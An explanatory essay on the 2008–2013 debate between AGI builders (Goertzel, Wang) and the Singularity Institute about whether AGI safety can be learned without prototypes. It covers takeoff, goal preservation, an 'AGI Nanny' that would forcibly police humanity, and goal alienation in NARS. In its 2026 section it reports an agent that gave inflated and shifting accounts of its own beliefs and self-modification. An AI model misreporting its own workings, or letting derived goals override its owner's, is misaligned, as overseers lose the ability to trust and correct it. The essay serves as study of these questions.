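# Whether knowledge of AGI safety requires building working prototypes

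## The dispute, the people and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and act across about as many domains as a person. Between 2008 and 2013, a small community of researchers tried without success to build one, while a still smaller group tried to work out beforehand how to keep such a machine from doing catastrophic harm. The two groups knew each other well but disagreed about method. Several of the builders held that people could learn about AGI safety only by building and studying early systems, and that theorists who had built nothing had little basis for alarming predictions. The theorists, most of them in or around a non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that an unsafe early system might itself cause a catastrophe.

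### The builders

The field took its name from a book title. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran the AI company Novamente, was collecting chapters from researchers who still aimed at general intelligence. His working title was "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an October 2013 interview, he told the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, that he found this title too edgy and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

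The word "general" marked a contrast with narrow AI, software that does one job. Goertzel and eleven other researchers explained the contrast in a roadmap for the field, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but much of it had to be reprogrammed before its skill could be applied to another problem. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, but it too would have needed substantial reprogramming to do insurance work. According to the roadmap, both lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old. As a practical target, the roadmap uses a test from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, under which a machine has reached the human level when it could take over most of the tasks that people do for pay.

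The parties never agreed on a stricter definition. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, while Muehlhauser defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Pei Wang, a researcher at Temple University, defined it as adaptation by a system with too little knowledge and too few resources for its tasks.

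The AGI research community was young. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist interested mainly in life extension, held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and paid for it themselves. Goertzel recalled finding there that many AI researchers privately had AGI ambitions but kept quiet for fear of their reputations. A full conference followed in Memphis in March 2008. Its organisers defined the aim on the AGI-08 website as creating "intelligence as a whole", by any available path, and accepted 49 papers. Safety and ethics were on the programme from the start. The AGI-08 workshop papers included one by Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj on stages of ethical development in AGI systems, and one by Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, on open-source AI. The conference became annual, and Wang edited a journal alongside it. The researchers had no common design, and Adams and colleagues wrote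 that there were nearly as many architectures as researchers.

Two of those architectures matter here, OpenCog and NARS. OpenCog, which Goertzel led, was an open-source framework that let several AI methods work on one shared store of knowledge. These methods included an engine for probabilistic reasoning and a component that learned small programs. OpenCog's developers listed "tools and protocols for AGI safety" among their long-term aims on the project's home page, *The Open Cognition Project*. Wang hoped his system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), would explain reasoning, learning and planning with a single theory. *AGI*, an annotated web list of such projects, credited NARS with inspiring OpenCog.

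### The Singularity Institute

The Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, developed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on the risks of advanced AI. Its starting point was the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine clever enough to improve its own design becomes better at improving it, and so on, until it far surpasses human intelligence.

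How fast that would go was an open question. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing effects. Every improvement makes the machine a better researcher, but the easy improvements come first, so returns may diminish. They expected the first effect to be stronger. If software was the bottleneck, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time somebody wrote it. They also argued that humans are unlikely to be near the upper limit of intelligence, since they are merely the first species able to produce a technological civilisation. People in this debate used "hard takeoff" to mean a rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence that is too fast for anyone to intervene. A slow takeoff would leave time to react.

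If a hard takeoff is possible, the machine's goals have to be right before it starts. This was the purpose of what the Institute called Friendly AI, an AGI designed from the outset to have goals that are good for humanity and to keep them even as it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues used Gandhi to illustrate how an AI might keep its goals. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not want people killed. An AI that could correctly foresee the effects of changing its own code should likewise refuse changes that would corrupt its present goals. Good and bad goals alike would therefore tend to persist, which is why the first version mattered so much. Giving an AI good goals in the first place looked harder. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) drew on moral philosophy and psychology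 to argue that human values are complex and that people are poor at specifying what they want.

### How close the two sides were

The sides shared some funding and staff. Goertzel described this overlap in an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, also published. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Novamente jointly paid to start OpenCog, using code from Novamente. The Institute paid for a full-time engineer and a part-time developer. Its *February 2008 Update*, a newsletter to supporters, announced the project and introduced Goertzel as the Institute's Director of Research.

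Goertzel was less closely tied to the Institute than his title suggests. He wrote that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog, and that other people ran the rest. After the executive director, Tyler Emerson, handed over to Michael Vassar, the Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title. He stayed on as an adviser until at least October 2013 and kept speaking at the Institute's yearly Singularity Summits. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the 2009 summit that he presented virtual pets and robot children as pathways to beneficial AGI.

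The camps did not divide into builders and theorists. Goertzel himself had a theoretical design, GOLEM, for a self-modifying AI that might keep its original goals. He thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, though it would need far too much computing power to run.

Goertzel wrote his 2010 post in response to many comments on his blog from readers influenced by the Institute. They said that building an AGI without a proof of its Friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. Goertzel called the belief behind these comments the "Scary Idea": that progress toward advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or close to it, would very probably end the human race. He later added that the commenters were not the Institute's leading people.

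The main texts appeared over about five years. In his 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Goertzel's post followed in October 2010. Muehlhauser, who joined the Institute in September 2011, then conducted a series of written dialogues with AGI researchers. His dialogue with Goertzel began in January 2012 and continued that April in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. His dialogue with Wang, Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, also appeared in April. In 2013 MIRI published posts on its site that drew on computer security and safety-critical software.

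Muehlhauser opened the first dialogue by listing views he and Goertzel seemed to share. According to the list, involuntary death is bad, and the right technology could prevent it. People can enhance themselves by merging with technology. Humanity is on a risky course and is unlikely to choose to halt technological progress. AGI is likely this century and will transform the world completely, after a slow or a hard takeoff. It is a potential existential risk, meaning that it could wipe humanity out, but it could be the best thing that ever happens to people if they handle it wisely. A good result will take careful effort. A few months later, Muehlhauser put a reworded list to Hibbard in Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. He reported that Goertzel and Wang had each agreed to it, though Wang's agreement depended on what one meant by "AGI".

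Both sides accept that AGI is a "potential existential risk", so the dispute is not between people who worry and people who see nothing to worry about. But they agree less than this suggests, because the phrase fits both somebody who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred and somebody who puts it at nine in ten. Goertzel made this point about the Institute's newest overview paper. He mostly agreed with it because he found its central claim, that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, so hedged that it was nearly obvious. He rejected the much stronger claim he kept hearing from the Institute's people in conversation, that disaster was almost certain unless an explicit theory of Friendliness came first.

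Goertzel complained that nobody had written down a clear argument for the strong statement. Muehlhauser agreed that no clear, formal argument for it had appeared, at least not to his satisfaction, and conceded that the view was common at the Institute. He made a similar concession that year to an outside critic, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) quoted Muehlhauser's comment that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or had not yet been answered "in clear argumentative writing".

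### Four claims inside one slogan

"You have to build it to know" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides moved between them.

- Experiments help: studying working systems adds to what people know about AGI safety.
- The necessity claim: nobody can have substantial knowledge of AGI safety without a working system to study.
- The standing claim: people who have built no such system lack grounds for confident statements about its safety.
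- The build-first claim: people should build early AGI systems now and make decisions about safety in the light of what those systems show.

Nobody denied that experiments help. Even Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that it would get easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came nearer. The other three claims each depend on more than experiments being helpful, and an everyday example shows what else they need.

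Suppose a walker finds a mushroom that is in no guidebook. Eating it would teach the walker something about whether it is edible, but there are other ways to learn. A chemist could test it for known toxins, and a mycologist might notice that its closest relatives are deadly. Now suppose that laboratory tests are useless and only eating the mushroom could settle the matter. A companion who has never tasted it may still have good grounds for warning against it, because a warning takes less knowledge than an assurance. It is enough to know that many mushrooms of that family kill. Finally, suppose the companion knows nothing about fungi and has no business warning anybody. The walker still knows no more about the mushroom, and it is no safer to eat. Whether to try it depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and how hungry the walker is. If the worst outcome were a nasty taste, trying it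 would be sensible even if a laboratory could easily test it first.

The necessity claim requires that every other source of knowledge falls short, including mathematics, existing software and what is known of human and animal minds. The standing claim also requires that a warning needs the same evidence as a promise of safety, and it counts against the builders too, since they had no working AGI to study in 2012. The build-first claim requires that people can survive the trial and learn from it, and that waiting would be worse than trying. Somebody could accept the build-first claim while rejecting the necessity claim, or accept the necessity claim and conclude that nobody should build anything.

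The mushroom analogy favors caution in one respect, because everyone knows that some mushrooms kill. Goertzel complained that nobody had shown a comparable danger in the AGI systems he and his colleagues meant to build. The usual argument was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people. He thought this was irrelevant because no one was proposing to pick a mind at random.

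### Three kinds of prototype

The word "prototype" was just as broad. In his 2010 post, Goertzel proposed to start with "artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters, robot maids and butlers". A video game character and an artificial toddler are very different things to study.

A toy program shows some behaviour of interest on a small scale and has no general ability. The Institute did not object to these. When it announced OpenCog in 2008, it told supporters that the early software would "fall extremely short of AGI", so the deeper ethical problems would arise in practice only later. Two years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote approvingly of what they called theoretical toy systems. Their example was the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's mathematical design for a program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. They hoped that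 researchers could extend such models step by step to less idealised settings. The build-first claim is easy to accept for toy programs, but it is unclear how much anyone can learn from a toy about a machine with general abilities.

Goertzel mainly had in mind a childlike general system that would learn across many domains from teachers, badly at first. In another October 2010 post, *what would it take to move rapidly*, he summed up his plan as "Build an AGI toddler first, then teach it, study it". The sample task in the book he had just finished asked an embodied system to build something surprising out of blocks. Adams and colleagues also based their milestones for the whole field on a child's mental growth from infancy to adulthood. No such childlike system existed. Goertzel told Muehlhauser in January 2012 that his team had implemented perhaps half of the OpenCog design, and that the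 finished program would be "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" in need of an education.

A system able to improve itself could redesign its own workings and possibly begin a hard takeoff. The necessity claim is most plausible for such a system, because nothing else behaves quite like it. But the build-first claim is also weakest here, because the experiment might leave nobody in a position to use the results. Goertzel did not propose to start with such a system. He proposed studying early systems until they yielded a solid theory, after which humanity would decide whether to create a superhuman AI capable of hard takeoff, with pausing as one option.

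The parties, then, disagreed less about toy programs and self-improving systems than their rhetoric suggests. They disagreed more about the childlike system, particularly about whether it could become self-improving before its makers noticed. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until a machine had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He attributed to the Institute's circle the view that the risk of an early-stage system taking off and modifying itself into something lethal was already too great to accept.

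## Ben Goertzel's case for building early systems and studying them

The fullest statement of the build-first claim is Goertzel's October 2010 post, which IEET republished. He called AGI ethics a very important problem but doubted that theory alone was the best way to tackle it. He proposed that researchers build early AGI systems, study their ethics as well as their cognition, and work towards a solid theory using both concepts and experimental data. Humanity would then decide collectively what to do next, such as going ahead, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check. Goertzel thought most AI researchers would find this approach unremarkable, and it resembles how people have learned about most of the things they make.

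The collective decision is the hardest step to picture, partly because Goertzel predicted in the same post that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress. Sixteen months later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente, explained at length why a ban on AGI research was unlikely. They argued that before any dramatic breakthrough, no law could separate AGI from ordinary useful software, and any country that held back would lose out to the others. After a breakthrough, they argued, the benefits would be too obvious to give up, and cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. OpenCog was also open-source, so anyone who disliked the collective decision could take the code and carry on alone. Goertzel knew this, and he worried more about nasty people misusing early AGI systems than about hard takeoffs.

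Goertzel and Pitt offered the AGI Nanny as one way to slow the development of highly advanced AGI. It would have at least human-level intelligence, the power to watch and police the world, and no inclination to radically modify itself. Ordinary science would continue, but the Nanny would forcibly prevent anyone from creating highly advanced AGI too early. Once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough, the Nanny would give up control. Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why this could not work, but they asked how a Nanny could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably.

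Muehlhauser had suggested in a paper that anyone building a Nanny would probably have to solve the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself. In their dialogue, Goertzel replied that a Nanny could be well above human intelligence without rewriting itself radically. Muehlhauser, following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, expected advanced AIs to try to improve themselves because this would help them achieve whatever goals they had. Goertzel thought this argument held only if many separate AIs were competing for resources. Whoever is right, the Nanny fits awkwardly into the programme, because it is meant to give people time to learn about AGI ethics, but they would need to know a great deal about AGI ethics before they could trust it with police powers over everyone.

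### Unpredictable minds and taught values

The 2010 post does not set out its argument for building as a list of premises, but four beliefs support it:

- A general intelligence that runs on realistic computing power will be partly unpredictable.
- People pass on human values mainly through interaction, and definitions capture those values badly.
- A hard takeoff is very unlikely until a system has plainly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human.
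- The period before that point will last long enough for people to learn from it.

Goertzel based his belief that AGI will be unpredictable on neuroscience and on his own practical design and theoretical work. If he is right, nobody can calculate beforehand everything an AGI will do, so watching one should teach people something, provided its behaviour has some pattern. A dog breeder cannot predict what a puppy will do on a given afternoon, but after raising several litters she knows a lot about the breed's temperament. Raising a few AGI systems is a sensible way to learn about them if they are unpredictable in the same way. But if temperament changes with intelligence, early systems may reveal little about more intelligent ones.

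Goertzel and Pitt recognised a version of this problem, writing that it is hard to predict how greater intelligence would change a human-like system of motives. They suggested that a person able to outwit everybody else might abandon ethical behaviour in favour of personal wants. They used this to argue against copying human motives and for giving an AGI explicit, fairly stable top-level goals from which it would derive the rest. It is also a reason to be careful with results from early systems of any design, since such a system may behave well because the people around it are more capable than it is.

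Goertzel gave more support for the belief about values. He described human values as fuzzy and constantly changing, and thought people grasp them largely through habit, empathy and remembered experience. He and Pitt turned this into a teaching plan that linked ethics to six kinds of memory. For instance, a system would use its memory of past episodes to judge similar situations, and its memory for procedures to store good habits that nobody had put into words. It would also need explicit reasoning, but its teachers would have to introduce that at the right time, because an AGI that had not yet learned to share with its peers would learn little from a lesson on the abstract nature of justice.

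The plan drew on the stages of ethical development that Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had presented in 2008. Their scheme combined Lawrence Kohlberg's psychology of moral reasoning, which centres on justice, with Carol Gilligan's, which centres on empathy and relationships. A pre-ethical mind shows empathy erratically and has no consistent regard for other people's rights. A conventional mind understands fairness, law and the Golden Rule, and empathises most with those who resemble it. A mature mind uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people and to make its principles into a coherent system. An enlightened mind gives up the illusion of moral certainty, feels compassion for all sentient beings and watches itself for lapses. Goertzel and Bugaj held that a mind could reach maturity only by deeply integrating logic and empathy. Goertzel and Pitt extended this requirement to all six kinds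 of memory.

It is unclear whether a machine would go through these stages, because the scheme came from research on human beings. Goertzel and Pitt gave one reason for doubt when they traced human empathy to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to people's ability to synchronise their breathing, neither of which a game character has. This partly supports the build-first claim, since raising an artificial child would be a good way to find out whether it develops as humans do. But its good behaviour would not show that it cared about anybody, because the plan started OpenCog off with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval, which would give it a reason to behave well either way. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted teachers to explain the reasons behind their praise and blame, which should help the pupil understand ethics, but it could understand what people value without wanting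 the same things.

### The time before a takeoff

Goertzel offered little more than opinion on hard takeoffs, and he did not know how to estimate the odds of one with any confidence. There is a fair argument that one would come only late, since teams of very clever people have found it extremely difficult to design a general intelligence, and a machine less clever than they are seems unlikely to redesign itself better than they could. But redesigning software mainly takes skill with software, and a machine might be brilliant at programming while being childish at everything else. Goertzel expected the finished OpenCog to have a roughly similar mix of abilities, and one of its components learned small programs. A test of all-round intelligence might not reveal the risk of a hard takeoff in such a system.

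Goertzel and Pitt were more cautious than the 2010 post. They noted that nobody had ever experimented with a system that repeatedly improved its own intelligence. Such a system might hit unknown bottlenecks or find unknown ways to speed up. They therefore recommended that early self-improvement happen slowly, and that the AGI have a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs before changing itself. This is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", which confines an AI to a sealed environment. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that consultation might slow self-improvement, which gives a competitor in a hurry a reason to skip it. They also hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics would correct any member that went wrong, but admitted that this would not protect anyone from a member whose intelligence suddenly surged.

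The case for studying early systems also assumes that there will be enough time to learn from them. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that progress would "ideally" be slow enough for people to revise their ideas at each stage, but that this depended on how fast AGI advanced. In 2012 they saw no danger that practical work would outpace ethical theory, and to keep it that way they recommended starting serious AGI development sooner. They reasoned that computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so turning the same AGI ideas into working systems would take longer in 2012 than in 2022. Starting early would therefore make progress slower and easier to manage.

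This clever argument responds to the Institute's own worry that spare hardware would already exist when someone found the right software. But early work also brings discoveries forward. Goertzel and Pitt expected exciting practical results to attract more resources to AGI, and then to research on its ethics. If most of the new money went to capabilities, starting early could shorten the period it was meant to lengthen.

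The build-first claim depends mainly on these two beliefs about takeoff and time. Even if AGI is unpredictable and people can convey their values only by teaching, building a toddler AGI would be a mistake if it might take off before anyone had learned much from it. But if early systems are harmless and there are decades to study them, building some would be sensible even if philosophers could define human values perfectly well on paper, because the experiments would carry little risk and might turn up surprises.

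Goertzel also argued for building AGI on the grounds that delay would do harm. Many people die every day, and he thought advanced AGI could cure diseases and help humanity survive its other dangerous technologies. He joked that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative worries amounted to killing his grandmother. This is a reason to want AGI soon, but it does not make an early system any safer to test, and a test that went badly would also kill the people he wanted AGI to save.

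Goertzel relied on judgement, without experimental evidence, for the two beliefs his case most depended on. In 2010 he also had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to end well if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but came without a proof. He expected people to identify the features that mattered by theorising about experiments on early systems, so the programme would produce some of the evidence needed to judge its own safety. In May 2012, at the end of his exchange with Muehlhauser, he acknowledged how far he was relying on intuition. He could fully argue only that a finished OpenCog might plausibly reach human-level intelligence, and might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He was applying to himself the standard he had applied to the Institute when he asked it for a written argument supporting its intuitions.

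### What OpenCog could have taught in 2012

Goertzel estimated that about half of OpenCog's design existed as code in early 2012. Implementing half the design would not necessarily produce half the intelligence, and he expected the finished program to have a childlike mind only if the design was right.

The OpenCog agents that existed when Goertzel and Pitt wrote were more modest. They controlled characters in a virtual sandbox, and their motives came from a psychological theory by Dietrich Dörner, in which an agent acts to satisfy several basic demands. These included energy; certainty, which encouraged the agent to explore and predict its surroundings; and affiliation, which led it to seek the company and attention of other agents. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they mainly wanted to understand how the demands interacted and influenced behaviour, and that they had not chosen the social motives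 specifically to promote friendliness.

Such agents could teach their makers how to handle competing goals, which is useful for anyone who wants to give an AGI several of them. An avatar that is low on energy but also wants company has to choose between the two needs, and a badly designed one might keep switching without satisfying either. But the agents could show very little about the ethics of a general intelligence. The plan to have human players teach them right and wrong in a shared game world had not yet been carried out. Psynese, a mechanism that would translate one OpenCog system's thoughts into terms another could understand, was also still only planned. Goertzel and Pitt considered it very helpful for keeping a community of AGIs ethically stable.

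This does not refute Goertzel, who never claimed that the work was finished. His experience with OpenCog could inform his views about software architecture and how hard AGI was to build, but he could not learn from it how a childlike general system would treat people.

### GOLEM and the necessity claim

Goertzel's most specific contribution to safety in these years was theoretical. In a short blog post, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), he described "goal drift", in which an AI that revises its code many times might end up, through unintended side effects, with different goals from those it started with. He wrote that he certainly had not worked out how to prevent this.

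By March 2010 Goertzel had a design, which he presented in *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (2010). The title came from a Chinese friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep nagging it about its original goals. The design appears to be the forerunner of GOLEM ("goal-oriented learning meta-architecture").

The design lets an AI rewrite most of itself while a few parts stay fixed. Suppose it runs a household robot. An Operating Program controls what the robot does, and a Searcher looks for better programs. For each candidate, a Predictor estimates what the world would be like if the robot ran it. A hard-wired Tester checks how well the Predictor would have predicted past events stored in a database. A Goal Evaluator outside the system acts as the parent and scores each predicted world, giving high marks if the family is safe and well fed. A fixed Metaprogram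 then installs the candidate with the highest expected score. The Metaprogram also looks for better Searchers and Predictors, so the robot can become much more intelligent while the Goal Evaluator stays the same.

If the goal includes preserving this arrangement, a new program that would disable the Goal Evaluator gets a low score, and the Metaprogram rejects it. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove the system would keep its structure as it improved, assuming that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He got partway through a proof, then set it aside for more practical work.

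Goertzel said that most of the difficulty ends up in the Goal Evaluator. If the evaluator is another AI of the same kind, it needs its own evaluator, a "Chinese Grandparent", and the series has to end somewhere, perhaps with a human or fixed code. Somebody also has to work out what keeping the family safe and well fed requires as the world changes, for example if the daughter becomes a vegetarian or the grandfather decides to refuse medical treatment. Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not that hard with modest limits on self-modification. He expected the really hard problem to be updating the goal while keeping to its original spirit.

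Goertzel thought highly of GOLEM, a design that he was not sure anyone could ever feasibly build. If GOLEM was real progress on safety, he made that progress on paper, which counts against the claim that safety knowledge requires prototypes. He also gave his theoretical work on GOLEM as one reason for thinking that AGI built with realistic resources would be unpredictable, another conclusion about safety that he reached without a prototype.

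GOLEM may show that an AI would keep its goals if its Goal Evaluator worked, but it doesn't show how to make one that works. A defender of the necessity claim could therefore reply that it provides only conditional knowledge. Such knowledge can still be substantial. In this case, Goertzel learned from it which part of the problem to worry about.

Goertzel said only that theory alone was not the most effective approach, which is milder than claiming that prototypes are necessary. The narrower claim that survives is that people may need to have an AGI built with realistic resources to learn how such an AGI will treat them. He still saw work for theorists here. He imagined an AGI taking its goals from a human population whose own desires changed as people dealt with the AGI, and he called the question of where those goals and desires would end up "a deep and difficult direction for theory".

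### Goertzel's view in the 2020s

Over the following decade, other researchers came to rely on building and experiment more than Goertzel did. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he wrote that it had become more common in AI to make more and more powerful learning systems, see what they can do, and work out theoretical explanations as needed. He described his own approach over several decades as more theoretical than experimental on the whole. He objected that researchers using the newer method barely tried to derive their designs from an overall conception of what a mind is.

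Goertzel also kept working on goal drift. In the title of a May 2024 post, he called provably safe AGI potentially "a Very Dangerous Concept". That December, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024), he returned to the question of how an AI could rewrite itself in ways its earlier versions would not have foreseen and still preserve certain critical features. As the title indicates, he was now willing to let the goals themselves change, provided the change was moderated.

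In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel replied on 1 October in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, and said his conclusion was largely the same as in his 2010 post. He again dismissed the argument from random minds. He argued that people would create "mind children" that began with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans, and that the most important work was to raise them well.

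One of his new supporting arguments was that intelligence and values tend to go together in practice. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, and humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. But mammals also nurse their young, and in 2012 Goertzel and Pitt had traced human empathy to this kind of bodily closeness. If they were right, the difference in compassion between mammals and reptiles may have more to do with parental care than with intelligence, and a machine might be intelligent without being compassionate.

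He also pointed to large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Developers can meaningfully influence how these models behave through training, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values. This added to his case, because in 2010 he could only predict that early systems would teach people something. It supports his view that people can convey values by training and interaction, but it is harder to say how far it supports his view of AGI. He denied in the same post that scaled-up language models would lead to AGI, and his own team was developing a very different system, Hyperon, because it thought language models lacked the necessary architecture.

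The schedule had changed most. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt had taken comfort from AGI's slow progress. In 2025 Goertzel expected human-level AGI in roughly 2029, possibly a little sooner, which left about four years for the study that was supposed to produce a solid theory of machine ethics. The collective decision also had fewer options. Pausing was one of them in 2010, but he now called a halt next to impossible and wrote of building AGI that "that ship has sailed". He put his hopes in decentralised development, in which so many people contribute to AGI and govern it that no single group's narrow goals can take over. That may be a good idea, but it is a different safeguard from studying early systems before deciding how to proceed.

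One reader commented on the post that Goertzel was wrong to accuse the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, because its thesis was about systems built with something like present techniques. The objection is fair, and it brings the two sides a little closer, since Goertzel also wanted to build AGI with different techniques.

In 2026 Goertzel finally had an early system whose ethics he could examine. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he described conversations with Max Botnick, an agent that ran on his team's internal chat server. Max combined ordinary language models, used for dialogue, with a thin layer of Hyperon's symbolic memory and reasoning. It kept a long-term memory and could modify its own code. Goertzel stressed that it was not human-level AGI.

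A colleague asked Max to audit seven of its beliefs about itself, and five turned out to be inflated when another colleague challenged them. Goertzel later used several language models to write a mathematical paper arguing that honesty is usually the best policy for sufficiently intelligent agents, and gave it to Max. Max replied that the paper assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty. It said its audit suggested otherwise, because a belief could look fine in one context and conflict with something the agent had stored in another.

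Goertzel agreed and added a theorem that puts an upper limit on an agent's overall dishonesty. The limit is a fraction with denominator λθ − B, where λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden inconsistencies that audits expose, and B reflects the cost of honest repair. The limit is useful only if the denominator is positive. For example, if B is 1 and λ is 10, audits have to expose more than a tenth of the hidden inconsistencies. If they expose none, no penalty is large enough, because the agent cannot avoid faults it cannot detect. The remedy is to schedule regular audits that compare different contexts, whether or not the agent suspects a problem.

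This resembles the 2010 programme on a small scale. Goertzel's team built an early system and examined its ethics, and he changed a theory as a result. The evidence is anecdotal, though. Much of the data consisted of the agent's own reports about its workings, and language models can describe themselves fluently but inaccurately. Max first reported that outside challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs, and later that it had exposed two. The correction to the theory also did not require an experiment, because a careful reader could have noticed that an agent cannot correct faults it cannot detect. However, Goertzel had missed this, and he noticed it through talking to the agent.

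The post's subtitle says that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly". When Goertzel asked Max about this a few days after the conversation, it replied that it had built and validated several of the pieces but that they were not yet running in its continuous loop.

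## Pei Wang's case that safety depends on knowing how the system works

Goertzel's case for building early systems depended mostly on his forecasts about takeoff. Pei Wang gave similar practical advice, but he derived it from a definition of intelligence. If his definition is right, nobody can settle an AGI's behavior at the design stage, and people will have to learn to raise one, much as parents learn to raise children.

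### Intelligence as coping with too little

In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, a pocket calculator uses no intelligence to multiply two numbers, because its rules guarantee the right answer and it always finishes in time. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger does use intelligence, because she knows little about the patient and has only minutes to act. She has to rely on whatever experience seems most relevant, and she may be wrong.

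Wang's course notes, *Objective and Path*, sort reasoning systems in the same way. A "pure-axiomatic" system has enough knowledge and resources for its problems in every respect, a "semi-axiomatic" system has enough in some respects, and a "non-axiomatic" system has enough in none. Wang designed NARS to be non-axiomatic. Its beliefs summarise its experience so far, and new experience can revise any of them. It also has to choose which tasks to work on, since it never has time for all of them.

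Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the choice of definition influences how research proceeds. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agreed that coping with too little knowledge is a key part of intelligence, but thought Wang's definition would be better if it referred to capabilities. Their suggestion matters for safety because a system could meet Wang's definition while being able to do almost nothing, and people who worry about AGI worry mainly about what it could do.

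### The argument of April 2012

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang denied that people could make an AGI safe by giving it carefully designed goals. He also denied that they should work out how to build a safe AGI before working out how to build an AGI at all. His reasoning in Muehlhauser and Wang goes roughly as follows:

1. The goals that an AGI actively pursues change with its experience.
2. Its conduct therefore depends on its education as well as its design.
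3. A useful theory of its education requires a good understanding of how it works.
4. People will learn most of that theory by interacting with "baby AGIs".
5. People therefore cannot work out safety first.

Wang had two further reasons for thinking a guarantee was impossible. Humans seldom reach consensus on anything, so it is unclear where the specification of an AGI's goals would come from. And an AGI with perfect goals could still do damage in an unfamiliar situation because it did not know enough. The point about ignorance is surely right, but well-meaning people can also do damage through ignorance, and we usually still think their intentions matter.

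### How a means becomes an end

*A General Theory of Intelligence* explains why Wang expected goals to change. He distinguishes original goals, which somebody gives the system, from derived goals, which the system creates as means to other goals. A subroutine in a conventional program runs only as part of the routine that called it, but NARS processes each derived goal independently because, Wang explains, remembering where every goal came from would take too many resources. A derived goal may also remain useful after the system has achieved or abandoned the original one. Wang took this idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 called it "functional autonomy" in people. Wang uses the term "goal alienation" for cases where a derived goal no longer serves the goal it came from, or even obstructs it.

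Suppose NARS runs a greenhouse, and the owner gives it the goal of keeping the tomatoes healthy. It learns that tomatoes need water and that the water comes from a tank, so it derives the goal of keeping the tank full. It derives this goal repeatedly because it also uses the tank to cool the air and mix fertiliser. Each derivation adds to the evidence that a full tank is desirable, but NARS keeps no permanent record that the full tank was for the tomatoes.

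One August the supply to the tank fails, so opening the valve would water the tomatoes but drain the tank. NARS summarises the evidence about whether an event is desirable in two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *f*, is higher when a larger share of the evidence is favourable, and the second, *c*, is higher when there is more evidence altogether. NARS combines them into an overall desirability, *d* = *c* × (*f* − 0.5) + 0.5, and pursues the event only if *d* is above a threshold, which in this example is 0.6. Before the supply failed, nearly all the evidence favoured opening the valve, so *f* was 0.9, *c* was 0.9 and *d* was 0.86. Now the goal of a full tank counts heavily against opening it. If *f* drops to 0.3 and *c* stays at 0.9, *d* is only 0.32, so NARS keeps the valve shut and the tank stays full while the tomatoes wilt.

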